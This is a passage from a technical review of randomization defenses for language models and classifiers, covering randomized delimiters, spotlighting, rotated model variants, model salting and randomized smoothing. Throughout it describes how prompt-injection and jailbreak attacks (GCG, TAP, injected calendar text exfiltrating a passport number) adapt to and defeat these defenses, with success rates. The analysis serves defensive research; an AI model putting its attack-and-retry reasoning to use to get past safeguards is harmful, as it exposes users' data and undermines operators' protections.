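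This is strong evidence that tests with fixed attacks overstate a defense's strength. It is weaker evidence about randomness, because Nasr and colleagues did not compare versions of the same defense with and without randomness. They also gave the attackers large amounts of computing power and say they were not studying how hard each defense was to break. A defense that made attacks take 50 times as much computation could still have failed their test.

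*Re-Triggering Safeguards within LLMs for Jailbreak Detection* (2026) describes a defense that disrupts a suspicious prompt with noise so that the model's own safeguards respond to it. The researchers took successful jailbreaks and varied where they added noise and how strong it was. Depending on the settings, the model answered as before, refused or produced gibberish. They report that the defense also withstands adaptive attacks. However, the noise experiment started with finished jailbreaks, so it measured how fragile they are, not how much noise slows the search for new ones.

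### When a redraw destroys what the attacker has learned

Changing a random value sets an attacker back only if what they have learned depends on that value. An attacker guessing a memory key byte by byte loses the bytes already found when the key changes. An attacker searching for an image that fools a noisy classifier keeps their progress when the noise changes, because the classifier itself stays the same, although the noise makes the next comparison harder.

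Data Sentinel, one of the defenses that Nasr and colleagues attacked, asks a model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the text it is checking. If the model fails, the defense treats the text as containing hidden instructions. The attack worked without recovering the key. It used text that redirected the main model without distracting the checking model, so a new key for every request would not have stopped it.

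The other defense, MELON, runs the model a second time with a different task and raises an alarm if the model takes the same actions. Its protection depends partly on the attacker not knowing that task. A search succeeded 76% of the time without any knowledge of the defense, and 95% of the time with knowledge of how it worked.

Secret randomness can hinder attackers more if it changes the model's weaknesses. *Query complexity of adversarial attacks* (2020) studies this in theory for classifiers trained with random choices that the attacker doesn't know. If these choices could put the boundary between classes in many different places, the attacker needs many queries to locate it. Replacing the classifier with one trained using new random choices would then make much of what the attacker has learned useless, provided the two classifiers have different weaknesses.

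The same distinction applies to language models. A prompt tuned to the exact wording of a hidden system prompt may stop working when the wording changes. But if the attacker has found a kind of request that the model was never trained to refuse, a new system prompt may make little difference. An attacker who knows the range of possible system prompts can also look for an input that works with most of them, which is the idea behind EOT. The operator would then have to change the range, because another prompt drawn from the same range would usually be vulnerable to the same input.

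## Randomized system prompts and delimiters

An operator can randomly reword the system prompt for each request, or randomize the delimiters that show the model where untrusted text begins and ends. If the delimiters are random and secret, an attacker who hides instructions in a web page or email can't forge the boundary. Researchers have mostly used random delimiters against prompt injection and reworded system prompts against jailbreaks.

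### Spotlighting

A language model receives the operator's instructions and any outside text as one sequence of tokens, so it can follow an instruction in an email as if it came from the operator. *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (Hines, Lopez and colleagues, 2024) proposes three ways to make outside text recognizable. Delimiting puts a marker before and after the text. Datamarking replaces every space in it with a special character. Encoding converts it to a format such as base64, which looks like random letters and digits but which capable models can decode. In each case, the system prompt explains the marking and tells the model not to follow any instructions in the marked text.

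They tested this with 1,000 documents, each containing an instruction to forget the task and answer with a single keyword. Without a defense, the attack succeeded in 50% to 60% of cases when GPT-3.5 Turbo summarized the documents. Delimiters cut the success rate by about half, datamarking reduced it to 3.1%, and encoding reduced it to zero. But encoding also made GPT-3.5 Turbo much worse at ordinary tasks, so they recommend it only for stronger models such as GPT-4.

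These results are for fixed markings. Hines and colleagues advise against plain delimiters because an attacker who learns the system prompt can write the closing marker. They argue that defenders must assume the whole prompt has leaked, and suggest choosing a new marker at random before each call and inserting it at random positions.

A fixed encoding can even help the attacker. ROT13, for example, replaces each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet. An attacker who knows the defense uses ROT13 can scramble an instruction in advance, and the defense will turn it back into plain English. This resembles a deputy attack on address randomization, in which the program applies the key for the attacker.

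### Polymorphic prompt assembly

Wang, Nagaraja and colleagues (2025), in *To Protect the LLM Agent Against the Prompt Injection Attack*, built a defense around random delimiters, which they call polymorphic prompt assembly. For each request, the program does the following:

1. It picks a pair of delimiters at random from a list.
2. It puts the user's text between them.
3. It picks a system prompt template and writes the chosen delimiters into it.
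4. It joins the two parts and sends them to the model.

To make the list, they started with 100 handmade delimiter pairs and kept the 20 that let through fewer than 20% of a set of strong attacks. A language model then produced variations, and they repeated the selection until they had 84 pairs that each let through at most 10%. Long delimiters with labels such as "BEGIN" worked best, while emoji delimiters always let through at least 10% of the attacks.

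They tested the defense on a program that summarizes text, with 1,200 attacks of 12 kinds, each sent five times. The attack success rate was 1.8% on GPT-3.5, 1.9% on GPT-4, 4.3% on DeepSeek-V3 and 8.2% on Llama-3.3-70B. Role-play attacks on the Llama model still succeeded 33% of the time.

With the same list of delimiters, five differently worded templates had attack success rates from 21% to 95% on GPT-3.5. Choosing among all five at random would have given an average of 47%, more than twice the rate of the best template alone. The main test used only the best template, so it randomized the delimiters but not the instructions.

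### The odds of guessing a delimiter

If a delimiter has k characters, each drawn at random from a set of N, a single guess is right with probability 1 ÷ N^k. The table compares three cases. The last is from *Strengthening Polymorphic Prompt Assembling* (Dorzhiev and Liu, 2026), which replaced the list with a new pair of delimiters for every request, computed from the time, a session number and a random value.

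| Delimiter | Possible values | Entropy | Chance of a correct guess in 10,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of a list of 84 | 84 | 6.4 bits | almost 100% |
| 5 random punctuation marks out of 32 | 33.6 million | 25 bits | 0.03% |
| 24 random hexadecimal digits | 7.9 × 10^28 | 96 bits | 1 in 8 × 10^24 |

The list of 84 delimiters offers little protection against an attacker who knows it, and Wang and colleagues published theirs with their code. An attacker who keeps guessing the same delimiter succeeds after 84 tries on average, and within 250 tries 95% of the time. One try might be enough, since a single text can contain all 84 closing delimiters.

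However, an attack can also succeed without the right delimiter. If it does so with probability r, and the list has n entries, Wang and colleagues give the chance of success per try as

P = 1 ÷ n + (1 − 1 ÷ n) × r

For n = 84 and r = 5%, this is 6.1%. Even an endless list would only lower it to 5%. Longer delimiters therefore protect against forged boundaries but do not reduce r, which a persistent attacker can exploit. If every try had an independent 5% chance of success, at least one of ten tries would succeed 40% of the time.

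Wang and colleagues used only this formula to analyze an attacker who knows the list. Their 1,200 attacks were taken or adapted from earlier research, so they provide little evidence of how the defense would perform against an attack designed for it.

### Attacks that do not need the delimiter

Dorzhiev and Liu compared the list with their 96-bit delimiters, using fixed attack texts. The table shows some of the success rates.

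| Attack | Model | List of 84 | New delimiter per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disguised spelling and urgency | Llama-3.3-70B | 88% | 38% |
| Disguised spelling and urgency | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 45% | 38% |
| Instruction split into parts | Llama-3.3-70B | 87% | 13% |
| Several techniques combined | Llama-3.3-70B | 40% | 20% |

The first two rows are based on 100 tries per setting and the others on 30. With 30 tries, the margin of error for a rate near 50% is about 17 points, not the 9 points the paper reports, so the last difference could be due to chance. The difference on DeepSeek could also be due to chance.

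The large improvements on Llama probably have little to do with unpredictability. As described, none of these attacks involves guessing the delimiter, so they would succeed equally often, on average, if the operator drew one delimiter of the new kind and never changed it. The new delimiters seem to work better because of their form, perhaps their length and clear labels. Testing a fixed delimiter of the same form would settle this.

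Using a new delimiter for each request does solve the problem of leaks. When an attack told the model to repeat the boundary markers, the model repeated them in all 30 tries, with either kind of delimiter. An attacker who could extract delimiters this way from a secret list of 84 would see half the list after about 58 requests and all of it after about 420. If the delimiter changes with every request, a leaked one is already useless when the attacker reads it, which is rarely true of a leaked address under address randomization.

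Still, the model needs the delimiter to find the boundary, so injected text might refer to "the closing marker" without containing it, which would be another kind of deputy attack. The attack that made the model repeat the markers shows that the model can follow such a reference, but that attack almost never made the model abandon its task.

### Spotlighting against adaptive attackers

*A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) points out that tests with fixed attacks don't cover attackers who use the model's responses to learn where a defense fails. Two groups have tested spotlighting against such attackers.

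Google's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes attacks that hide text in a calendar invitation to make Gemini 2.0 disclose a user's passport number. The researchers inserted special tokens throughout the retrieved text and told the model not to trust instructions between them. They used three automated attacks. In Actor-Critic, one model writes the text and another suggests improvements. Beam Search adds random tokens and keeps those that make success more likely. Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP) explores many rewritten versions and drops the weak ones.

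| Attack | No defense | Spotlighting, attack built without it | Spotlighting, attack built against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actor-Critic | 97% | 18% | 82% |
| Beam Search | 99% | 13% | 65% |
| TAP | 100% | 75% | 82% |

Spotlighting looks strong against two of the three attacks until the attacker takes it into account. The attacks took between 1,080 and 25,038 queries to find their best texts against spotlighting. Each needed fewer queries than it had against the undefended model, but the texts it found were less effective.

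Nasr and colleagues got much the same result with an automated search of up to 800 queries per scenario. The last two columns give the median number of queries until the first success, excluding scenarios where the search failed.

| Model | ASR, no defense | ASR, spotlighting | Queries, no defense | Queries, spotlighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 99% | 13 | 14 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100% | 99% | 14 | 14 |
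| GPT-5 Mini | 75% | 47% | 58 | 73.5 |

Spotlighting made almost no difference on the first two models but helped on GPT-5 Mini. In the published examples, the successful texts presented the attacker's action as a step the assistant had to take before it could finish the user's task, and did not imitate a delimiter. A secret delimiter would not stop this, because the model can identify exactly where the outside text begins and still treat its claims as true.

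Neither study is a clean test of random delimiters. Nasr and colleagues do not report choosing their markers at random, and they say the markers identify trusted text, whereas Hines and colleagues mark the untrusted text. A secret marker would have stopped any attack that relied on copying it, but these attacks could evidently succeed without doing so.

### FlexLLM

FlexLLM, the defense by Chen and colleagues, changes both the decoding settings and the wording of the system prompt. In a setup phase, it tests all 3,990 combinations of 19 temperatures, seven top-p values, six top-k values and five answer-length limits. With each combination, it sends the model harmful requests from AdvBench, a standard collection, and records whether the answer contains "I'm sorry". It turns the results into weights and adds further settings close to the existing ones. For each user request, it then draws a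 setting at random according to the weights.

The published formula for the weights, 1 ÷ (refusals + 1), favors settings that led to fewer refusals of harmful requests. A setting that led to 99 refusals would be one hundredth as likely to be chosen as one that led to none. Since the aim of the paper is to find safe settings, this is probably a mistake in the description.

The system prompts are all rephrasings of one eight-word sentence, "You are a helpful, respectful, and honest assistant." ChatGPT writes the rephrasings and may change up to ten words. Chen and colleagues test each version on AdvBench and keep only those that perform well.

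The FlexLLM evaluation used five open models with about 7 billion parameters each and prompts from four attacks: Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), PAIR, AutoDAN and DeepInception. AutoDAN changes and recombines prompts over many generations, and DeepInception hides the request in nested fictional stories. The results compare FlexLLM with six other defenses: filtering unnatural text, splitting words into unusual tokens, reminding the model to be responsible, showing it examples of refusals, having it check its own answer, and SafeDecoding, which, like FlexLLM, changes how the model chooses tokens. The table shows the average ASR over the four attacks.

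| Model | No defense | Best rival | FlexLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphin-Llama2 | 33% | 23% | 15% |
| Vicuna | 9% | 2% | 3% |
| Llama 2 Chat | 3% | 1% | 1% |
| Guanaco | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Falcon | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Chen and colleagues conclude that FlexLLM was the most effective defense on three of the models. By these averages, it beat every other defense only on Dolphin, a model without safety training, and tied for best on three others. No attack had worked on Guanaco or Falcon even without a defense, so there was nothing to improve.

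Even FlexLLM's win on Dolphin is doubtful, because the rival defenses' figures come from attackers who could also choose the decoding settings that were worst for the defense. In another table in the paper, where attackers did not have that choice, the defense that shows examples of refusals had an average ASR of 11.5%, compared with 14.5% for FlexLLM. An operator can remove this choice without randomness by fixing the settings.

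Chen and colleagues also compared the full defense with a single fixed setting and with random settings that had not gone through the selection. The averages over the four attacks follow.

| Model | Fixed setting | Random settings | FlexLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphin-Llama2 | 50.5% | 49.0% | 14.5% |
| Vicuna | 11.5% | 13.0% | 2.5% |
| Llama 2 Chat | 2.5% | 3.5% | 0.5% |
| Guanaco | 5.0% | 5.5% | 0% |
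| Falcon | 10.5% | 3.5% | 2.5% |

Random settings were clearly better than the fixed one only on Falcon. On the other models, nearly all the benefit came from selecting safer settings and prompts. The paper does not compare FlexLLM with its own best setting and prompt held fixed, and an operator would need that comparison. The figures are also somewhat unreliable. Attacks on Guanaco, for example, succeed 5% of the time with a fixed setting here but never in the main results without a defense.

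The transfer attackers in these tests did not know the defense and used prompts prepared for an earlier study. The paper also tests an adaptive attacker, who misleads the setup phase by telling the model to avoid phrases such as "I'm sorry". GCG and AutoDAN both scored 0% in this test, but it used Llama 2, on which both had already scored 0% without any defense.

Chen and colleagues report no tests of repeated tries, even though FlexLLM redraws its settings for every request. If every prompt had the same 14.5% chance of success per try on Dolphin, at least one of ten tries would succeed 79% of the time. The success rate would rise more slowly with repeated tries if the chances differed between prompts, but the published averages don't show whether they do.

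### The effective entropy of a pool of prompts

A pool of 1,000 system prompts has about 10 bits of entropy, but this matters only if the attacker has to know which prompt is in use. Suppose a given input works with a share q of the prompts. The pool's effective entropy against that input is then

log₂(1 ÷ q)

This is 10 bits if the input works with only one prompt in 1,000, 1 bit if it works with half of them, and 0.15 bits if it works with 90%. When the operator redraws the prompt for each request, an attacker whose input works with a fraction q of the prompts needs 1 ÷ q tries on average, however large the pool is.

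The same calculation applies to delimiters. The attack with disguised spelling succeeded 38% of the time against delimiters with 96 bits of entropy, so their effective entropy against it was 1.4 bits. If repeated tries were independent, an attacker would need fewer than three on average to succeed.

Rephrased versions of a sentence probably share most of their weaknesses, because the meaning and the model stay the same. The Gemini researchers found some indirect evidence for this by having another model paraphrase the outside text, which changes the attacker's wording instead of the operator's. The success rate of Beam Search, which relies on exact strings of random tokens, fell to 5% even when the attacker had prepared for the paraphrasing. TAP, which writes ordinary sentences, still reached 95%. Attacks that work through their meaning can evidently survive a change of wording, and rewording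 the system prompt doesn't change the attacker's text at all.

Choosing the instructions more carefully may not be enough either. Robust Prompt Optimization (RPO), another defense that Nasr and colleagues attacked, uses an algorithm to find the protective wording that best resists known attacks. New attacks succeeded against it 96% to 98% of the time. A pool of such wordings would help only if an attack that worked on one usually failed on the others.

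A leaked system prompt helps an attacker against other prompts in the pool, because the attacker can have a language model write similar versions and test inputs against all of them. A leaked random delimiter doesn't help the attacker predict the next one.

### Protection against attacks prepared in advance

Defenders can reply that these measures add almost no delay and still stop many attacks. Polymorphic prompt assembly takes 0.06 milliseconds per request, while Wang and colleagues estimate 30 to 500 milliseconds for filters based on a separate model. Dorzhiev and Liu report that their version adds 2.7 microseconds, although their detailed timings imply 2.7 milliseconds. Either is negligible next to the half second or more that a model typically takes to answer. In a test with 100 harmless requests, the answers scored an average of 5.00 out of 5 with the new delimiters and 4.96 without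 any. As with address randomization, ordinary users seem not to notice random delimiters.

The reply is strongest for prompt injection, where the attacker often can't see the model's answer or try again on the same victim. An attack written for a different prompt may fail permanently. But if the victim uses a widely available assistant, attackers can rehearse on their own accounts. The Gemini researchers spent less than $10 to build an attack text that was highly successful against undefended Gemini 2.0 Flash, and they measured its success on conversations they hadn't used to build it. Since spotlighting did not increase the number of queries an attack needed in their tests, rehearsing against it would probably not cost much more.

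## Rotating and randomly choosing model variants

An operator can also vary the model itself, using either entirely different models or copies of one model with slightly different training. An attack that defeats one variant may fail on another, but whether this protects the service depends on how the operator uses the variants.

### Three ways to use several variants

The service can pick a variant at random for each request, or use one variant at a time and replace it on a schedule. It can also send each request to several variants and answer only if all of them treat it as safe.

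Suppose a harmful prompt never gets an answer from variants A and B, but gets one from variant C 30% of the time.

| How the service uses the variants | Success per try | Success within 20 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Random variant for each request | 10% | 88% |
| One random variant, kept for all 20 tries | 10% | 33% |
| All three must comply | 0% | 0% |
| Always A | 0% | 0% |
| Always C | 30% | 99.9% |

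If the server picks a variant at random for each request, an attacker only has to resend the prompt until it reaches C, the weakest variant, and C complies. If all three variants must comply before the server answers, A and B block every attempt. Replacing variants on a schedule stops an attacker who has to succeed while A or B is in use, but not one who can wait for C.

Always using A would be just as safe against this prompt and would need a third of the computation. But another prompt might work only on A, and the operator can't know in advance which variant will resist which prompt. Requiring agreement protects against each prompt as well as the best variant would, even though the operator doesn't know which one that is.

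Requiring variants to agree helps less when they share weaknesses. If each of three variants complies on 30% of tries, independently of the others, all three comply on 2.7% of tries, and an attacker has a 42% chance of succeeding within 20 tries. If they always comply on the same tries, the success rate stays at 30% per try. Real models probably fall in between, since different models tend to wrongly comply with the same requests.

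Requiring variants to agree also blocks more harmless requests. If each of three variants independently refuses 2% of them, the service refuses 5.9%. The N-variant systems used in computer security can compare outputs directly, but a model service has to compare the variants' safety decisions, because two harmless answers rarely have the same wording.

### A filter and a random choice among eight models

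Chen, Paliwal and Yan (2023), in *Jailbreaker in Jail*, combined several models with a filter. Two of them later worked on FlexLLM. Their system handles a request as follows:

1. It sends the request to eight models: two versions of ChatGPT, Google Bard, an Anthropic model and four copies of Llama 2 in three sizes.
2. It scores the toxicity of each answer with Perspective, a tool for detecting abusive comments.
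3. It scores the quality of each answer with a classifier that recognizes refusals and a measure of how well the answer fits the question.
4. It subtracts the toxicity score, multiplied by a chosen weight, from the quality score.
5. It picks an answer at random from those above a threshold.

They tested the system with four adversarial prompts. The table converts their percentages into numbers of models.

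| Prompt | Harmful answers | Refusals | Other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| 2 | 0 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| 3 | 1 of 8 | 3 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| 4 | 3 of 8 | 1 of 8 | 4 of 8 |

The full system gave no harmful answers and no refusals. Chen and colleagues report this as a reduction in attack success rate from 37.5% to 0%, but 37.5% is the share of models on which the most successful prompt worked. The average success rate over the four prompts was 15.6%.

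The filter can explain the whole reduction. Without it, a random choice among the eight models would have returned a harmful answer to prompt 4 on 37.5% of tries. If each model's answers to that prompt were either always harmful or always harmless, five tries would have produced at least one harmful answer 90% of the time. Once a filter has removed every harmful answer, the ASR is 0% even if the system always returns the first remaining answer instead of choosing randomly. The paper doesn't test random choice without the filter, or an attacker who retries.

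The filter could even make the system less safe, because it discards refusals. In the example with A, B and C, it would discard the refusals from A and B and keep only C's answer. If the toxicity score missed the harm, the attacker would succeed on 30% of tries, compared with 10% for a plain random choice. The score could easily miss dangerous instructions written in polite language, since Perspective scores text for abuse.

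### Why a mixture can beat any single model

Random choice does poorly in the example with A, B and C because A and B are safer than C against the only attack. Suppose instead that one attack always defeats A but never B, and another does the reverse. An attacker who knows which model is in use succeeds on the first try. If the service chooses between A and B at random, each attack succeeds only half the time.

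If M variants have entirely separate weaknesses, a single try succeeds with probability 1 ÷ M. *MTDeep* (2017), an early proposal for image classifiers, calls this kind of difference between networks "differential immunity". It treats the choice of network as a game between the defender and the users, some of them malicious, and calculates how often to use each network. The advantage fades with repeated tries. With ten variants, an attacker who tries ten times has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once.

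Pinot and colleagues also describe attack and defense as a game. For any fixed classifier the attacker has a best attack, but the defender can then find a classifier that handles this attack better. That classifier has a different best attack, so no pair of fixed choices is stable. They propose mixing the original classifier with one that does well against the best attack on the original.

They illustrate the benefit with a small set of points, eight of which an attacker can push across the classifier's boundary. Retraining the classifier protects five points but exposes four others, leaving seven. If the defender instead chooses between two classifiers with equal probability, two of the original attacks still always work, six work half the time, and three new ones also work half the time. The expected number of successes is

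2 + 6 × 0.5 + 3 × 0.5 = 6.5

That is slightly better than retraining, for an attacker who tries each point once.

Later theory clarifies when mixing helps. *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (2021) shows that if both sides can randomize, the game always has at least an approximately stable solution. However, the theorem by Pinot and colleagues assumes that the attacker is penalized for changing inputs. *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification* (Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues, 2023) shows that without this penalty, every randomized two-class classifier has a deterministic counterpart that does at least as well. That counterpart may not be one of the models in the mixture, so the operator might have to build it.

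*Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification* (Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues, 2025) uses graph theory to study the advantage that randomness can have when there are more than two classes. For example, take three images from three different classes, and suppose the attacker can turn any two into the same altered image. A deterministic classifier must give each altered image one label, so it can protect at most one of the three originals, or 33%. A classifier that picks randomly between the two possible labels is right half the time for each original. But if the attacker can try twice, the random classifier has only a 25% chance of being right both times, which is worse than the deterministic classifier's 33%.

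### An attack designed for the mixture

Even when the attacker gets only one try, tests can show a benefit from mixing that isn't real. Pinot and colleagues tested their mixture with an attack that follows the average gradient of the two models. Dbouk and Shanbhag prove in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) that, for simple linear classifiers, this amounts to attacking an averaged model that the service never uses. The altered image may then fool neither model, even if the attacker could easily have fooled one of them.

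Their own attack, ARC, goes through the models one at a time, starting with the one the service uses most. For each model, it searches for a change to the input that fools that model, and keeps the change only if the mixture's average accuracy does not rise. The table shows accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10.

| Defense | Average-gradient attack | ARC |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture of two models, built as Pinot and colleagues propose | 61.1% | 40.7% |
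| Mixture of three models trained to have different weaknesses | 43.4% | 14.9% |

A single model trained on adversarial examples kept 45.7% accuracy under a standard gradient attack, so the mixture of two looked 15 points better but was 5 points worse. Dbouk and Shanbhag found the same reversal in all 16 combinations they tested of network, dataset and limit on the attacker's changes.

A simple calculation shows why the 61.1% was too good to be true. The service used the robust model for about 90% of requests. The other model had trained on attacks against the robust one but had no defense against attacks on itself, so suppose an attacker can always fool it. On the 45.7% of images where the robust model holds, the mixture is then right 90% of the time. On the rest, the attacker can fool the robust model, which leaves at most 10%. The mixture's accuracy is therefore at most

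0.9 × 45.7% + 0.1 × 54.3% ≈ 47%

even if no altered image ever fools both models. Dbouk and Shanbhag found that the operator did best by always using the robust model.

Their follow-up, *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (2023), is more favorable to mixing. A random mixture is never less robust than its worst member, which is not guaranteed for a system that averages its members' outputs. A mixture of two models can be more robust than the better one only if the attacker can fool the weaker model on fewer than twice as many images as the better one.

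A single attack can defeat most of a set of variants even when attacks built for one variant rarely work on another. In the mixture of three models, each model correctly classified about 87% of the images that attacks had altered to fool one of the others, so their weaknesses seemed largely separate. Yet ARC reduced the mixture's accuracy to 14.9%, which means that each altered image fooled about 2.6 of the three models on average. An operator who tests only whether existing attacks carry over between variants will miss this weakness. An agreement rule would be vulnerable to the same kind of joint attack.

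### Salting a language model

Many companies build services on the same few language models, so a jailbreak developed on one copy of a model may work on every copy. The security company Sophos compares this to attacks on stolen password databases. Attackers once calculated the scrambled forms of common passwords in advance and reused them across databases, until systems began adding a different random value, called a salt, to each password before scrambling it.

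Vörös's *Locking it down* describes a similar technique for language models, which Sophos presented in 2025. The technique builds on earlier research which found that a model's internal values shift in a particular direction when it is about to refuse. Sophos locates this direction by comparing the average internal values for harmful and harmless prompts. It then trains the model further to keep giving suitable answers, including refusals, but without its internal values lining up with the original direction on harmful prompts.

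The test used 300 GCG prompts for each of two models with about 7 billion parameters. All of the prompts worked on the original models.

| Model | Original | Salted | General knowledge score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-7B-Chat | 100% | 2.75% | 46.8% |
| Vicuna-7B | 100% | 1.35% | 49.2% |

The knowledge scores come from MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, and salting did not change them by more than the usual variation between runs. But MMLU does not measure whether a model has started refusing harmless requests more often.

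Ordinary further training on the same data, or a change of system prompt, left the success rate at roughly 40% to 60%. Some of the training data came from AdvBench, the collection that also supplied the harmful requests for the test. But because salting and ordinary training used the same examples, familiarity with such requests can't explain why salting did so much better.

These results measure how well old attacks work when reused. Vörös does not report a new search against a salted model, and an attacker with access to the salted model's weights could rerun GCG against the new refusal direction. An attacker with only query access can't run GCG on the salted model directly, but might salt a copy of the original model and prepare the attack there.

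Whether that would work depends on how much salted copies differ from each other. A password salt is random, but the published description of the training includes no random value, only a penalty for using the original direction. Two companies that salted the same model could therefore end up with similar variants. Testing attacks developed on one salted copy against another would show how much protection each company gets from its own salt.

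The evidence on salting supports replacing the original model rather than adding variants to a random pool. If a service chose between the original and a salted copy with equal probability for each request, each of the 300 prompts would still work at least half the time. An attacker who tried a prompt three times would have at least an 87.5% chance of success.

### Replacing image classifiers on a schedule

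Replacement has had more testing on image classifiers. *Morphence-2.0* (Amich, Kaboudi and Eshete, 2022) uses a pool of ten classifiers and replaces the whole pool after 1,000 queries. To make each variant, it adds random noise to the weights of a base model and retrains the result on rotated, shifted or otherwise altered training images. It also trains some variants on adversarial examples.

In one experiment, an attacker used queries to find images that fooled the first pool of model variants, then tried those images on the next four pools. With the same rotation schedule, about 87% of the successful attacks failed on the later pools for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, but only 21% failed for CIFAR-10.

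This fits their measurements of how often an image that fools one variant also fools another. The table compares variants retrained on the same images with variants each retrained on a differently altered set. FGSM changes an image in one step using the gradient, while SPSA relies on queries. None of these variants was trained on adversarial examples.

| Dataset and attack | Same training images | Different training images |
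|---|---|---|
| MNIST, FGSM | 88% | 80% |
| MNIST, SPSA | 52% | 40% |
| CIFAR-10, FGSM | 95% | 86% |
| CIFAR-10, SPSA | 84% | 78% |

Training variants on different images only slightly reduced the transfer of attacks between them. Adding stronger noise to the weights, which makes variants differ more, generally lowered accuracy on MNIST.

Both versions of Morphence replace their pools of variants, but neither chooses randomly within a pool. The original uses the variant that is most confident about the image. Version 2.0 first checks whether the image looks unusual and, if so, sends it to the variants trained on adversarial examples. Against projected gradient descent on CIFAR-10, the original classified about 10% of images correctly and version 2.0 up to 52%. Since both replace their pools, the gain must come from the check for unusual images. A filter also provided much of the protection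 in *Jailbreaker in Jail*. In the Morphence test, the attacker prepared the images on the base model and did not adapt them to the pool.

### Rotation and vetoes in malware detection

*Effectiveness of Moving Target Defenses for Adversarial Attacks in ML-based Malware Detection* (Rashid and Such, 2023) compared several of these designs against attackers who did adapt. The classifiers label a program as malicious or harmless based on features such as the system functions it uses. The attacker adds or removes features to get malware labeled harmless, within rules meant to keep the malware working.

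In one attack, the attacker prepares altered programs using several substitute models and submits only those that fool at least three quarters of the models. Without access to the defenders' training data, this attack fooled the weakest defenses up to 96% of the time on two sets of Android programs and 42% on a set of Windows programs. Another attack copies features from harmless programs, one query at a time. It succeeded 69% to 90% of the time on average, depending on the dataset, and beat most defenses within 100 to 150 queries.

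Two of the four moving-target defenses hardly varied their models. MTDeep's calculation always chose a single best model, and DeepMTD creates new models only when the system is idle. A third, StratDef, chose among different types of models for each request and was often among the hardest to fool. Rashid and Such resubmitted the altered programs from the substitute-model attack to StratDef 100 times each. On average, the programs got through 95% of the time on one Android dataset, 65% on the other and 53% on the Windows dataset. At 53% per try, at least one of five independent tries would succeed 98% of the time.

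Rashid and Such found the replacement schedule of Morphence, the fourth defense, by submitting one program thousands of times and noting when the answer changed. They inferred that Morphence replaces its pool of models after at most about 1,000 queries. An attacker who needs 100 queries can therefore finish long before the next replacement, unless other users' queries trigger it first. Rashid and Such recommend that replacement not depend only on users' queries and that operators assume attackers will learn the schedule.

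Rashid and Such also tested veto voting, in which the system calls a program malicious if any one of its models does. This is the agreement rule, since malware gets through only if it fools every model. The attack that used substitute models and had no access to the training data never succeeded against veto voting on the Windows dataset, and the query attack succeeded only about 20% of the time on one Android dataset. But veto voting also had a much higher false alarm rate than most other defenses, a rate they consider unsuitable for malware detection.

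## Randomized smoothing: averaging over many noisy copies

When a service picks one model at random for each request, a single unlucky draw can produce a harmful answer. Randomized smoothing, which Lucas and colleagues tested on images, instead takes a majority vote over many noisy copies, so the randomness makes the decision more predictable. Two opinion polls of a thousand voters usually give similar results for the same reason, even though nobody can predict what one randomly chosen voter will say.

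### What a vote does to the odds

Suppose each noisy copy of a prompt gets a harmful answer with probability p, independently of the others. With 11 copies, the harmful side wins if it gets at least six votes, which happens with probability

P = Σ C(11, i) × p^i × (1 − p)^(11−i), for i = 6 to 11

| Chance per copy | Vote of 3 | Vote of 11 | Vote of 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10.4% | 1.2% | practically 0 |
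| 40% | 35.2% | 24.7% | 2% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 64.8% | 75.3% | 98% |

Adding more copies to the vote makes the majority outcome more certain, whether that is a refusal or a harmful answer, so it helps the attacker when most copies get a harmful answer.

A vote over 11 noisy copies does not stop an attacker who resends the same prompt, because the system draws new noise each time. Each try has a 1.2% chance of success, so the attacker has a 69% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 tries. The average number of tries rises from 5 to 86, about 17 times as many, but the operator has to run the model 11 times for every request. Reusing the same noise for the same prompt, as in the frozen classifiers of Lucas and colleagues, would protect better against such an attacker.

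An attacker who changes the prompt is looking for a version with p above 50%, and voting makes early progress toward it harder to see. Without a vote, the attacker needs about 155 tries per version to tell a 10% chance of success from a 20% chance, at the error rates used earlier. With a vote of 11, the same two versions succeed 0.03% and 1.2% of the time, and telling them apart takes about 570 tries per version.

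### The theorem for images

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved how far an attacker can change an image without changing the vote. A proof of this kind is called a certificate. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, independently for each pixel value. Suppose the most common label has a probability of at least p_A over the noise, and every other label has at most p_B. Then the vote stays the same for any change smaller than

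R = (σ ÷ 2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, and the size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values. With σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.99, no other label can have more than 1%, so the radius is

R = 0.5 × Φ⁻¹(0.99) = 0.5 × 2.326 ≈ 1.16

The noisy copies form a cloud of points around the original image. In the worst case for the defender, the region where the classifier gives the correct label ends at a flat boundary, and the attacker pushes the image straight toward it. Since 99% of the cloud is on the correct side, the boundary must be 2.326 standard deviations from the center, a distance of 1.16. Changing the image moves the whole cloud, and until the center reaches the boundary, more than half of the points are on the correct side. The Neyman-Pearson lemma from statistics shows that no other boundary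 is worse for the defender.

The proof makes no assumptions about the classifier or the attack, so it also holds against an adaptive attacker. However, the radius is small. If an attacker spreads a change of 1.16 evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, each value changes by about 0.02, or five of the 255 brightness steps. The certificate also proves only that the decision is stable, so the theorem certifies a wrong label if the classifier confidently assigns it.

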